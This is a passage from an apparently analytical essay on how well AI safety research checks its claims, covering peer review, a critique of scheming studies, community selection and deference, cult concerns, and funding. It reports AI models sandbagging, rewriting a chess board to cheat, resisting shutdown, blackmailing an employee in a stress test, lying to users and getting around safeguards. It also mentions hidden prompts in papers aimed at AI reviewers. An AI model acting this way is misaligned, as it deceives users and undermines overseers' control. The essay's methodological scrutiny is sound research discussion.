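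Safety researchers at AI companies face a different kind of review. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before release and commented mostly on how the work would look. Another former researcher said it was much easier to get approval for claims about AI's benefits than about its downsides. If so, OpenAI's published research may understate the risks, whereas critics usually suspect the AI safety field of overstating them.

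### Two attempts to measure the problem

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for signs of outside checking in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim, though nine had a substantial discussion of their own limitations. Authors in this field seem to be good at admitting doubts but rarely get anyone else to test their claims before publication.

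This was a pilot study, and Navaie classified the papers alone. Finding none in a sample of ten is consistent with a true rate of up to about 28%. Navaie is now working on a sample of at least 30 papers, with a second person to check the classifications. Navaie also proposes a code of practice that would require an independent replication of every major safety claim, and so has an interest in finding that replications are missing.

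The measure itself has a bigger weakness, because other teams usually replicate a study after it comes out, and the original paper can't cite their work. A paper that five teams later confirmed would still score zero. The pilot also didn't include ordinary machine learning papers for comparison, and Navaie acknowledges that independent replications are uncommon in that field too.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied a different sort of isolation, between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. Ethics researchers focus on present harms such as biased algorithms, and many think talk of extinction distracts from those harms. They are therefore well placed to notice weak assumptions in safety research, if the two groups talk to each other.

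Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers in the set, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics camp. Just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, so the link depends on a few people.

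The camps are less separate than these figures suggest. Roytburg and Miller found that 51% of the authors they counted had published work matching both the safety and the ethics keywords. Specialists in any field write mostly with one another, and the study didn't compare safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring fields. Researchers can also criticise each other's work without becoming co-authors. But the study excludes preprints and forum posts, where the isolation could well be worse.

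### Talking apes and scheming machines

The most detailed criticism of the field's methods comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Summerfield and eleven colleagues there reviewed research on scheming, in which an AI secretly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want, and compared it with efforts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

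Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The researchers had raised her like a child and tended to see language in such moments. Then Herb Terrace, a Columbia University psychologist, recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and counted what Nim did. He found that trainers had unknowingly prompted many of the signs. One 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

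Summerfield and colleagues think that much research on AI scheming relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, doesn't specify what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they reviewed had passed formal peer review. Most were by a small, overlapping group of authors who expect AGI soon.

In one study of "sandbagging", or hiding abilities, researchers instructed a model to answer questions on dangerous topics incorrectly. It did, and they concluded that governments should worry about models underperforming on purpose. But a model that simply follows instructions would do the same. In another study, researchers looked for cheating by models that were playing chess against a powerful program. Their definition of a hack included unexpected moves, since these might be meant to confuse the opponent,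 although a bad move would look no different. (OpenAI's o3 model did try to rewrite the board in 74% of its games, so Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding in that case.)

They also suggest a control for tests in which a model resists being switched off. Researchers often tell a model to answer as many questions as it can, whatever happens, and then tell it to shut down. To check whether the threat of shutdown affects the result, researchers could tell the model to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better. If the model wavers just as often over dessert, conflicting instructions explain the result and there is no need to suppose it wants to survive.

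None of this proves that models don't scheme. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better evidence because they take the danger seriously. Their point about missing controls would apply no matter who ran the studies.

A researcher who had worked on four of the papers that Summerfield and colleagues discuss welcomed their critique and accepted much of it. The researcher agreed that anyone claiming to know how likely a model is to misbehave needs a control group. But a single case can disprove a claim such as "this model always follows its rules". Anthropic's experiment in which a model blackmailed an employee over an affair was a stress test designed to find such a case. Summerfield and colleagues wrote that the experimenters "admit" in supplementary material to designing the scenario to encourage blackmail, whereas the researcher says they had stated the experiment's purpose prominently.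 That purpose is a good defence of the experiment, but it also means that nobody should use the result to estimate how often models would blackmail people in normal use.

Summerfield and colleagues object to statements that models "understand" or "pretend", and compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster without being one. The researcher firmly rejected this objection, replying that people mostly deal with one role, the helpful assistant, so what that character seems to believe and want matters for safety whatever the underlying model is like. Another commenter pointed out that deception is hard to define without mentioning beliefs, because to deceive someone is to try to make them believe what you don't. Using mental language seems reasonable as long as researchers also test simpler explanations, as the dessert experiment would.

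In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London looked for cases of scheming outside the laboratory, because laboratory scenarios had been criticised as contrived. They collected more than 183,420 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that people had shared on X, and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over that period, while the number of posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold.

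These incidents show that some of the behaviour seen in experiments, including lying to users and getting around safeguards, also happens in ordinary use. However, the 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a category that includes open disobedience. People also tend to share surprising conversations, so the count can't show how common the behaviour is. It could rise because more people are using AI agents, even if each agent behaves as well as before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues have answered the objection about artificial settings, but controls are still needed.

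### What peer review would add

Formal peer review might not have caught these problems. Reviewing a technical paper is hard and unpaid, and according to Transformer, overworked academics increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. The organisers of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, have condemned the practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that ask an AI reviewer for a favourable verdict.

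Peer review is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. By the time reviewers approve a study of a model, the developer may have replaced that model. One LessWrong commenter who had moved from neuroscience called the wait for peer review an "insane slowdown" in the exchange of ideas.

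Forum criticism can be quick, and everyone can see it. Readers of Bates's essay challenged its choice of average, and a critic examined the model behind *AI 2027* and criticised it in detail within months of its release. A journal's reviewers usually write in private, so if they find a serious flaw, other researchers may never hear of it, and the authors can send the same paper elsewhere.

Publishing the materials behind a result can be more useful than either. Summerfield and colleagues criticise research on scheming, but they credit the researchers with high standards for releasing code and data. When staff at METR or Apollo publish their tasks and methods, a sceptic can rerun the test with a better control, which nobody can do with the TaskRabbit story.

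Some people in the field want a proper journal anyway. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, the organisers of one called *Alignment* describe peer review in their field as "particularly fragmented". *An alignment journal features and policies* sets out their plans and is blunt about the forums, where they say most work never gets a deep expert review unless it is very popular. They intend to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines and pay them roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under one proposed scale, a good but not excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would earn

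$100 + (20 × $20) + $100 = $600.

A reviewer would also write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. That would preserve criticism that journals normally keep private. But authors who can't accept the summary could withdraw the paper. Nothing would then be published, so readers might still miss the harshest reviews.

### Matching the check to the claim

How much a check is worth depends on what someone is claiming.

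| Claim | Forum comments | Journal or conference review |
|---|---|---|
| An argument or calculation is sound | Strong for popular posts | Strong but slow |
| An idea is new | Weak if commenters have all read the same work | Strong if reviewers know the older research |
| A model behaved in a certain way | Can question the design | Can question the design |
| An event will happen by a certain date | Can question the assumptions | Can question the assumptions |

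Forums are good at catching mistakes in probability calculations because a patient reader who knows some mathematics can find them from the text alone. A reviewer from another discipline is more likely than forum readers are to know that someone solved the same problem decades ago. A reviewer can notice that an experiment lacks a control, but someone has to run the experiment with the control to learn whether it changes the result.

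Rerunning a test requires access to the model. Outsiders can repeat experiments on models that the public can use or download, at least until the developer withdraws them. If the model is unreleased, only the company and any evaluators it gives access to can check the result, so neither commenters nor journal reviewers can repeat the test.

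## Recruitment, deference and dissent inside the community

Reviewers and commenters tend to miss mistakes they share with the author. How well the AI safety field checks its own claims therefore depends on who joins it and how members treat people who disagree.

### Who joins

Effective altruists are mostly young, white and male. In the 2020 EA Survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, about 71% of respondents were men, 76% were white and 82% were under 35. People chose whether to answer, so the figures may not match the whole movement. *Doing EA Better*, a long essay that about ten anonymous effective altruists published in January 2023, describes the typical member as a man from an upper-middle-class family who studied philosophy, mathematics, computer science or economics at an elite university and spent time on LessWrong as a teenager.

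Most of the essay's writers work on existential risk themselves. They think organisations in the movement keep producing Sams by hiring inexperienced but "value-aligned" people ahead of outside experts. In theory a value-aligned person is anyone who wants to do the most good, but the writers say that in practice the person must also accept other views, including utilitarian ethics and putting subjective probabilities on beliefs. New recruits may meet few people who reject these views, because young AI safety researchers can now, according to Transformer, find training and funding without leaving the field's "ideological island".

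Shared training is a bigger worry than age or sex, because people who studied the same things have the same gaps in their knowledge. The fifth step of Carlsmith's argument, for example, depends on how governments and companies would react after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage. A community that recruits mainly programmers, mathematicians and philosophers has fewer people who would notice a mistake in that step.

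### What selection can do on its own

A field can also end up far more worried than the public without anyone in it reasoning badly. Suppose 10,000 people hear about AI risk and each forms an honest opinion. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 2%. The log-odds of their estimates, ln(p/(1 − p)), follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. Only people who put the chance above 10% care enough to change careers.

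| Estimated chance of catastrophe | People | Join the field? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 3,200 | No |
| 1% to 10% | 5,500 | No |
| 10% to 50% | 1,250 | Yes |
| Above 50% | 50 | Yes |

About 13% of the people join, because the 10% threshold is 1.13 standard deviations above the median in log-odds (−2.20 compared with −3.89). Half of those who join are more than 1.52 standard deviations above the median, which corresponds to a probability of about 17%. A journalist who surveyed the field would therefore report a median of 17%, more than eight times the 2% median among everyone who considered the question.

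A second filter widens the gap. If only members with estimates above 30% feel strongly enough to write books and give interviews, the median estimate among these spokespeople is about 39%, although they make up only 2% of the original 10,000.

A similar selection affects which arguments get written. People who think AI will probably kill everyone may spend years looking for new reasons to think so, while people who find the idea silly seldom spend a month writing a rebuttal. A newcomer who reads everything available could find many more arguments for doom than against it, even if the unwritten arguments against it are just as good.

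Selection does not prove that the field is wrong. In the example, the true risk could be 2%, 17% or anything else, because the calculation uses only people's opinions and no facts about AI. Defenders of the field can also reply that the people who join may be the ones who understood the arguments best, and that every field has this filter. People who think viruses are harmless rarely become virologists, and nobody discounts virology for that reason. But virologists can point to experiments that would have shown if they were wrong, and AI safety researchers have no such evidence about extinction.

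The best way to test whether specialists' estimates reflect knowledge or selection would be to pick people by lottery, pay them to study the strongest arguments on both sides for several months, and ask for their estimates before and after. The group's median should stay near 2% if selection explains the field's views, and rise towards 17% if specialists know something that the public doesn't. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a rough version of this test, superforecasters who hadn't chosen AI as a career still gave much lower estimates than specialists after months of debate with them. That points towards selection, though superforecasters are an unusual group too, and they may have lacked the technical knowledge to judge the specialists' arguments.

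People who change their minds are also evidence. Holden Karnofsky publicly dismissed AI risk before coming to take it seriously, and later wrote about why he had been dismissive. Selecting only people who were worried from the start can't explain his change of mind. A fair count would also include people who stopped taking the risk seriously, but they are harder to find because many of them presumably left the community.

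### When agreement counts twice

Most people in any field take many of their beliefs from colleagues. Deference saves time, and a beginner who trusts experienced researchers will usually do better than one who trusts nobody. It becomes a problem when someone counts the same judgement several times because several people have repeated it.

Suppose a newcomer thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2%, which is odds of 1 to 49. She believes that an able researcher who studies the question is three times as likely to come away alarmed if the danger is real as if it isn't. She then meets five alarmed researchers. If each of them worked it out alone, she should multiply her odds by 3 five times:

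3⁵ × 1/49 = 243/49, or about 5 to 1.

Her probability rises to 83%. But if one researcher worked it out and the other four trusted the first, she has heard only one independent judgement. She should multiply her odds by 3 only once, which gives odds of 3 to 49, or a probability of about 6%. In both cases, all five people sincerely tell her the same thing.

The mistake can also reinforce itself. The first researcher sees that four respected colleagues agree, becomes more confident, and tells the next newcomer so. People can prevent this by keeping two estimates, one based only on the reasons they have examined and one that also considers what others think. Someone pooling opinions should use the first, because the second already includes other people's opinions. A p(doom) given without explanation could be either estimate.

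### Deferring to Yudkowsky

The best-known argument about deference in this community concerns Yudkowsky. In 2022 he published an essay on LessWrong saying, in effect, that humanity was almost certain to die and could only hope to "die with dignity". In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) replied that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel knew the subject well, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

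Garfinkel pointed to the reaction to Yudkowsky's essay as evidence that people were deferring. The essay had few substantial arguments, yet he couldn't imagine it causing the same stir under another author's name. He worried that people who absorbed its conclusion would neglect other dangers, become miserable or, in the worst case, do something violent.

People had two obvious reasons to trust Yudkowsky: he had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, and he had developed many of the original arguments. Garfinkel responded with a list of Yudkowsky's past predictions about technology that he considered wrong or overconfident. He also questioned how much trust a pioneer deserves. The first person to take the COVID-19 lab-leak theory seriously, for example, isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some are early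 only because they became confident before the evidence justified it.

The sharpest objection in the comments came from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. He agreed that too many people relied on Yudkowsky's views and that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but he thought Garfinkel was punishing originality. He argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that most people with clean records have never made a bold claim. If the community listens only to cautious people, he argued, it will end up listening to people who are deferring to others. Ngo would instead rely on Yudkowsky to identify which ideas to take seriously, but lower the probabilities Yudkowsky gives them.

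Ngo illustrated this with a decision about funding an organisation whose value depends on whether Yudkowsky's main claims are right. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of them and Ngo is 10% sure. A funder could halve Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, give the result 30% of the weight, and give Ngo's view the other 70%:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205.

The answer is about twice Ngo's own figure of 10%. Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a grant decision, because so much else about the grant is uncertain.

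Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that the factor is often much larger. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, work to prevent a deadly pandemic can save humanity's future in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, as Shah believed, that work keeps more than half its value. Ngo replied that a funder who adopts Yudkowsky's pessimism about AI should also adopt his pessimism about what money can do to help.

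Ngo is right that a source can be excellent for ideas and poor for probabilities, but his own method depends on the evidence he objected to. Anyone who halves Yudkowsky's figure needs a reason to halve it rather than divide it by ten, and the obvious evidence is how Yudkowsky's earlier predictions turned out.

Garfinkel warned in the post that his examples were cherry-picked. He later conceded that he should have explained how he chose them, and that he hadn't really shown how to weigh them against Yudkowsky's experience. He still thought people should publicly discuss the records of influential thinkers. Some readers would have preferred him to answer Yudkowsky's arguments. Specialists should do that, but someone with only ten hours to spend on an unfamiliar technical subject has to use some of them to work out whom to believe.

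### Cremer and Kemp's account of pressure

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021) criticised the assumptions of the whole field, whereas Garfinkel criticised one man's estimates. They were writing from inside the field, as Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Cremer and Kemp called the dominant way of thinking the "techno-utopian approach". Its followers define an existential catastrophe as anything that prevents humanity from reaching a vast and technologically advanced future, even if nobody dies. By that definition, a peaceful world that never industrialised again would be a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp argued that most people don't hold the values behind this definition, and that a small group shouldn't decide for everyone which futures count as disasters. They didn't claim that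 AI is safe, and they complained that leading writers dismissed the option of stopping dangerous technologies. MIRI's staff now campaign for a halt of this kind.

In a post on the EA Forum, Cremer and Kemp said they had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over their paper. They wrote 28 versions and had more than 20 people review it, choosing about half of them because they expected them to be sceptical. Many reviewers argued politely and improved the paper. Others accused the pair of bad intentions, and some tried to stop them from publishing it. Cremer and Kemp said senior scholars feared that criticising central figures in effective altruism would put funding from Open Philanthropy and similar sources at risk, though the pair didn't know whether this fear was justified.

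Funders responded quickly and publicly. MacAskill wrote that the story pained him and offered to help find funding for in-depth criticism of effective altruism. A commenter from Open Philanthropy said that whoever had warned Cremer and Kemp about how the organisation would react had not spoken for it. The head of EA Funds, another grantmaker, said it was interested in paying for critiques of popular ideas in the movement.

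Other commenters thought the reviewers had disliked the paper because it was weak. One complained that it attacked too many things at once, asserted points instead of arguing for them, and ignored obvious replies. This commenter thought that a field that withdraws funding from its critics has terrible standards, but that it may reasonably stop funding people whose criticism is consistently poor. Another commenter objected that the funders would then decide which criticism of their own views was poor.

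Cremer and Kemp didn't name the reviewers, so outsiders can't compare their account with anyone else's. They said that no funder had threatened them, and that the pressure came from colleagues who guessed what funders would want. This is somewhat reassuring about the funders, but the problem remains, because scholars who fear losing a grant keep quiet whether or not the fear is justified. The paper still came out, and it reappeared in 2024 as a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

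### Anonymous critics and prizes for criticism

*Doing EA Better* cites Cremer and Kemp's experience as one reason it was published anonymously. It argues that effective altruists love "shallow" criticism, such as the suggestion that a charity deserves a rating 12% higher, but resist "deep" criticism, which implies that a basic assumption or a prominent person is wrong. It says they are especially resistant when the criticism is phrased in an outsider's vocabulary.

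The writers' main example is an entry to a 2022 contest the movement held for criticism of itself. Its pseudonymous author warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. The entry won nothing, and FTX collapsed that November. The judges look foolish in hindsight, but one correct warning is weak evidence about the contest as a whole. Someone would need to check how many of the other losing entries were also right.

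The group later posted parts of the essay separately. One reader replied to the part titled *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* that deep criticism does badly because most of it is poorly argued. The reader's example was an essay in which the philosopher Alice Crary called the movement "a textbook case of moral corruption". The reader added that no movement enthusiastically funds people who say that about it. This is probably true, so outsiders shouldn't expect a movement to fund its harshest critics.

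The community does give its critics considerable attention. The EA Forum's *Community epistemic health* page lists *Doing EA Better* with 270 points and 384 comments. In 2020, two years before the dispute over Yudkowsky, 80,000 Hours published Lempel, Wiblin and Harris's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, a long interview that gave a critic a large and sympathetic audience. A regular critic of the movement reports in *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA* that many effective altruists read critical essays in full and prefer the more rigorous ones. The same critic has sometimes felt frightened and doesn't rule out having to choose words carefully to be heard.

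Rationalists also disagree openly about AI. In 2025 Zack Davis, a longtime member, listed examples for Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter writing a book about the community. Many members criticised *AI 2027*. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, expected progress in language models to level off before systems more like the brain overtook them. Jessica Taylor, formerly of MIRI, had argued in 2019 that people have an incentive to believe AGI is near because this belief makes their projects look important.

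Members who dispute a forecast or a famous person's p(doom) generally do so under their own names, while those who criticise the movement's leaders or funding often use pseudonyms. Readers can therefore expect to hear about internal disagreement over how soon AGI will arrive, but the small number of signed complaints about the leadership doesn't show that insiders see no problems with it.

### The charge of cultishness

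Some outsiders regard the rationalist community as a religion or a cult, and therefore consider dissent within it irrelevant. Ian Duncan, a software engineer, makes this case at length in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026). He describes a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025 at which nearly 500 people listened to a choir while the chandeliers dimmed one by one. At the darkest moment the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told them, "Guys… I don't think we're gonna make it." Arnold helps to run LessWrong, where, as Raemon, he proposed a menu of epistemic status labels. Duncan also mentions psychological workshops that former participants call coercive.

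Davis had already answered the comparison with religion in his emails to Metz. Most rationalists, he wrote, think of AI risk as they think of asteroid strikes, simply as something that could happen. He thinks it is a mistake to judge a belief by the kind of story it resembles. His logic is sound, since people can sing about a danger whether or not it is real. But ceremonies can make a belief harder to give up, because a member who stops believing may also lose friends and a place in the choir.

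The splinter groups are a more serious matter. The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists, have links to six violent deaths. Read, a journalist outside the community, asks in *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults* why rationalism has produced so many cult-like groups. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist who writes for Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, asks the same question in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* Brennan interviewed ten people connected with such groups, some of them friends or former partners. These relationships made the interviews unusually candid but also created an obvious risk of bias, which Brennan admits.

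Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, though some of these groups seem to have harmed nobody. Staff at Leverage Research, an independent organisation, developed a theory meant to explain the whole human mind. They questioned one another for many hours at a time, and some came to believe that harmful mental processes could pass from person to person. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor, but some later meant it more literally. The organisation broke into factions that fought one another with occult rituals. Former members told Brennan that no single person was to blame, and that teams with practical projects stayed fairly normal.

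Brennan begins with Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, known as the Sequences, which seem to promise that readers can learn to think far better than other people and help to save humanity. This attracts some people who are desperate for help and are disappointed to find an ordinary community. Rationalists also admire people who take ideas seriously, which means acting on whatever an argument implies, even if it breaks the usual rules. Most of Brennan's interviewees said that beliefs had done more damage than isolation or bullying. Brennan thinks the Zizians became violent because they accepted an obscure theory of decision-making that says a person should always escalate when threatened. One man accused of murder seems to have had little contact with the group's leader beyond reading her blog.

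Jessica Taylor, who knew people in both groups, told Brennan that rationalists distrust mainstream experts and try to work things out for themselves, which some of them can't do well. "They do outsource their thinking to others," she said, "but not to the typical authorities." Someone who rejects society's usual checks and then relies on a friend's thinking has neither those checks nor their own reasoning to catch a mistake.

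Fear of AI makes some people more vulnerable. Someone who believes humanity may soon die out but lacks the skills for AI research or policy may attach themselves to any project that claims to help. According to Brennan, the unlucky ones end up in a dysfunctional group.

The cases are good evidence that the community's norms can be dangerous. When people are expected to act on strange conclusions, every mistake can do more harm, and the community doesn't always stop its members in time. It is hard to infer from these cases how common such disasters are, because nobody has counted the rationalist groups that turned out well or compared them with other groups in the San Francisco area, where intense experiments in psychology have a long history. The writer Ian Leslie says most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians. Brennan points out that the same readiness to ignore convention led rationalists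 to take COVID-19 seriously while many others were still saying that masks didn't work.

None of this changes the chance that an AI system will escape human control, because the case for that danger doesn't depend on the Zizians' decision theory or Leverage's theory of the mind. But it can affect how much to trust claims that rationalists make without evidence. Brennan found that groups stayed healthy when their work brought them up against the outside world, and went wrong when they mostly analysed one another. METR does well by that standard because it can test its staff's beliefs against whether an AI model finishes a programming task, whereas a circle of friends who have talked one another into a high p(doom) has no such check.

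The Center for Applied Rationality falls between the two. Brennan reports that its staff did not always keep teaching, management and therapy separate. But they tested most new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour, and dropped those that didn't seem to help.

### The TESCREAL argument

In a 2024 article, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a different attack, on the origins of the community's ideas. The article appeared in First Monday, the journal that also published Ahmed and colleagues' study. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, which has a page promoting the article. Torres is a philosopher who used to support longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority.

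Gebru and Torres's term TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism all look forward to technology transforming humanity, through radical self-improvement, superhuman AI or expansion into space. Gebru and Torres argue that the values driving the race to build AGI come from the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes survive in the AGI movement, and that its members use talk of "safety" to avoid responsibility for the harm their systems do now. They recommend building AI systems that have defined tasks and that people can test properly.

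Critics object to grouping the seven movements together as "TESCREAL". James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, has compared the idea to a conspiracy theory. The movements include people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people who want to ban it, so belonging to the group is a poor guide to what someone will do. An idea's disreputable origins also don't make it false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered the statistics of correlation, which scientists of every political view now use.

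The argument does apply to warnings that depend on the movements' values. If someone calls a future catastrophic because humanity never colonises space, people who don't share that ambition can reject the conclusion, as Cremer and Kemp also pointed out. The warning that AI might kill everyone doesn't depend on such values, because a person can reject all seven movements and still not want to die.

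*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) builds on Gebru and Torres's history and looks for its effects in published research. The study used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety's share of the papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

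Part of this contrast comes from how Silva sorted the papers. Each paper could belong to only one main category, and the definition of ethics included research on discrimination, while the definition of safety covered misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper about a racist algorithm would therefore usually count as ethics, whoever wrote it. Silva also found that, of the 254 papers in the whole collection that focused on race, only three described racial harm as a matter of safety. The sorting affects this finding less, because it doesn't depend on how many papers went into each category.

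The figures support Silva's view that safety researchers have defined their subject narrowly, but they can't show that eugenics is the reason. Researchers might leave racism out because they don't care about it, or because ethics researchers already study it. In either case, a government that relies only on AI safety organisations for advice will hear little about discrimination, even if everything those organisations say about extinction is correct.

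## Who pays for the research and what the money may do

Funding partly determines what AI safety researchers study. According to Transformer, US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field turn to donors who worry about advanced AI.

### Where the money comes from

The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its AI safety and security grants at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and, if the year goes to plan, more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's staff committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

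Single grants have grown too. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years and Epoch AI $68 million over three. Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians, whose advisory panel Gowers joined, got $10 million in initial funding 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so a few people decide how to spend much of the field's money.

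Outsiders can easily underestimate these sums. Transformer counted just over $205 million from Coefficient Giving since January 2024 for groups "navigating transformative AI". The funder's own totals for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million. Transformer may have used a narrower category or an earlier cut-off, or Coefficient Giving may not have published some of the grants yet.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which dates from 2019. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, his priorities include speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches for AI. Epoch AI's *Funders*, which lists donations of $70,000 or more, shows that Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI about $47.8 million since June 2022, and that Tallinn and the fund have given about $1.2 million. Coefficient Giving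 accounts for roughly 96% of the money in the donations listed with an amount.

A field that relies on one donor is vulnerable. Effective altruists learned this in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, which sponsored the contest that Bates entered, collapsed along with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, cites the head of an animal charity who thinks effective altruists now know not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Epoch AI's list suggests that some AI safety organisations still have no real alternative to doing so.

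Much larger sums may be coming from Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes what the company, its staff and its founders have set aside for charity. The table values all of it at the offer price.

| Source | Approximate value | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable for giving the money away |
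| Shares pledged by staff | $20 billion | Many staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching of those pledges | $46 billion | Depends on the staff's pledges |
| Seven founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Not legally binding; the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell |

Most of this money may go to other causes. Anthropic's early gifts include money for a San Francisco food bank, and charities working on global health and animal welfare are hoping for donations. But 1% of the total in the first three rows would be about $1.4 billion, more than a year of AI safety grants at the rate Coefficient Giving describes.

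Anthropic also has long-standing ties to the existing funders. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a key figure in effective altruism's early days but now denies any link to it. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* points out that Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025.

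### How money can affect research

Funders can shape a field without telling any researcher what to find, because they help decide which organisations exist. Coefficient Giving's staff write that when they think an organisation is missing, "we consider it part of our jobs to help create it", and they have set up a programme called Project Tailwind to find founders. Even if every researcher it supports is honest, a funder influences how many people look for signs of catastrophe and how many look for reasons to doubt it. Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget has grown about sixfold in two years. That growth could multiply the number of papers warning about AI several times over, even if the evidence of danger stayed the same.

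Researchers also guess what funders want. Cremer and Kemp's colleagues feared losing grants, although no funder had threatened them. Such guesses can also influence which subjects researchers study. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". His criticism is partly that of a rival, since his organisation has its own research priorities.

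Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe joked in 2024 about why academics were joining in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have a different problem, because they can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, and money can't replace that access. A company that dislikes a report could refuse access next time. No payment would change hands, so nobody could detect the pressure from lists of grants.

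### What medicine has learned about sponsors

In medicine, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared manufacturers' studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 studies with other sponsors found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 manufacturers' studies would. The evidence on harmful side effects was too limited to show whether the two groups differed.

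Standard quality checks didn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most checks, and better on blinding (hiding who receives which treatment). A careful reader of a single sponsored study might therefore find nothing wrong with it. One warning sign was that sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often.

Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, argues that drug companies that pay for trials usually also design them, analyse the data and draft the articles, either themselves or through contractors. The companies can compare their drug with a weak alternative, choose a favourable dose, or leave trials with disappointing results unpublished. About 70% to 75% of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research firms rather than to independent researchers.

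Studies don't always find a link between industry funding and positive results. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a review of surgical trials, lists 11 earlier studies of sponsorship in surgery. Five found a link, and six didn't.

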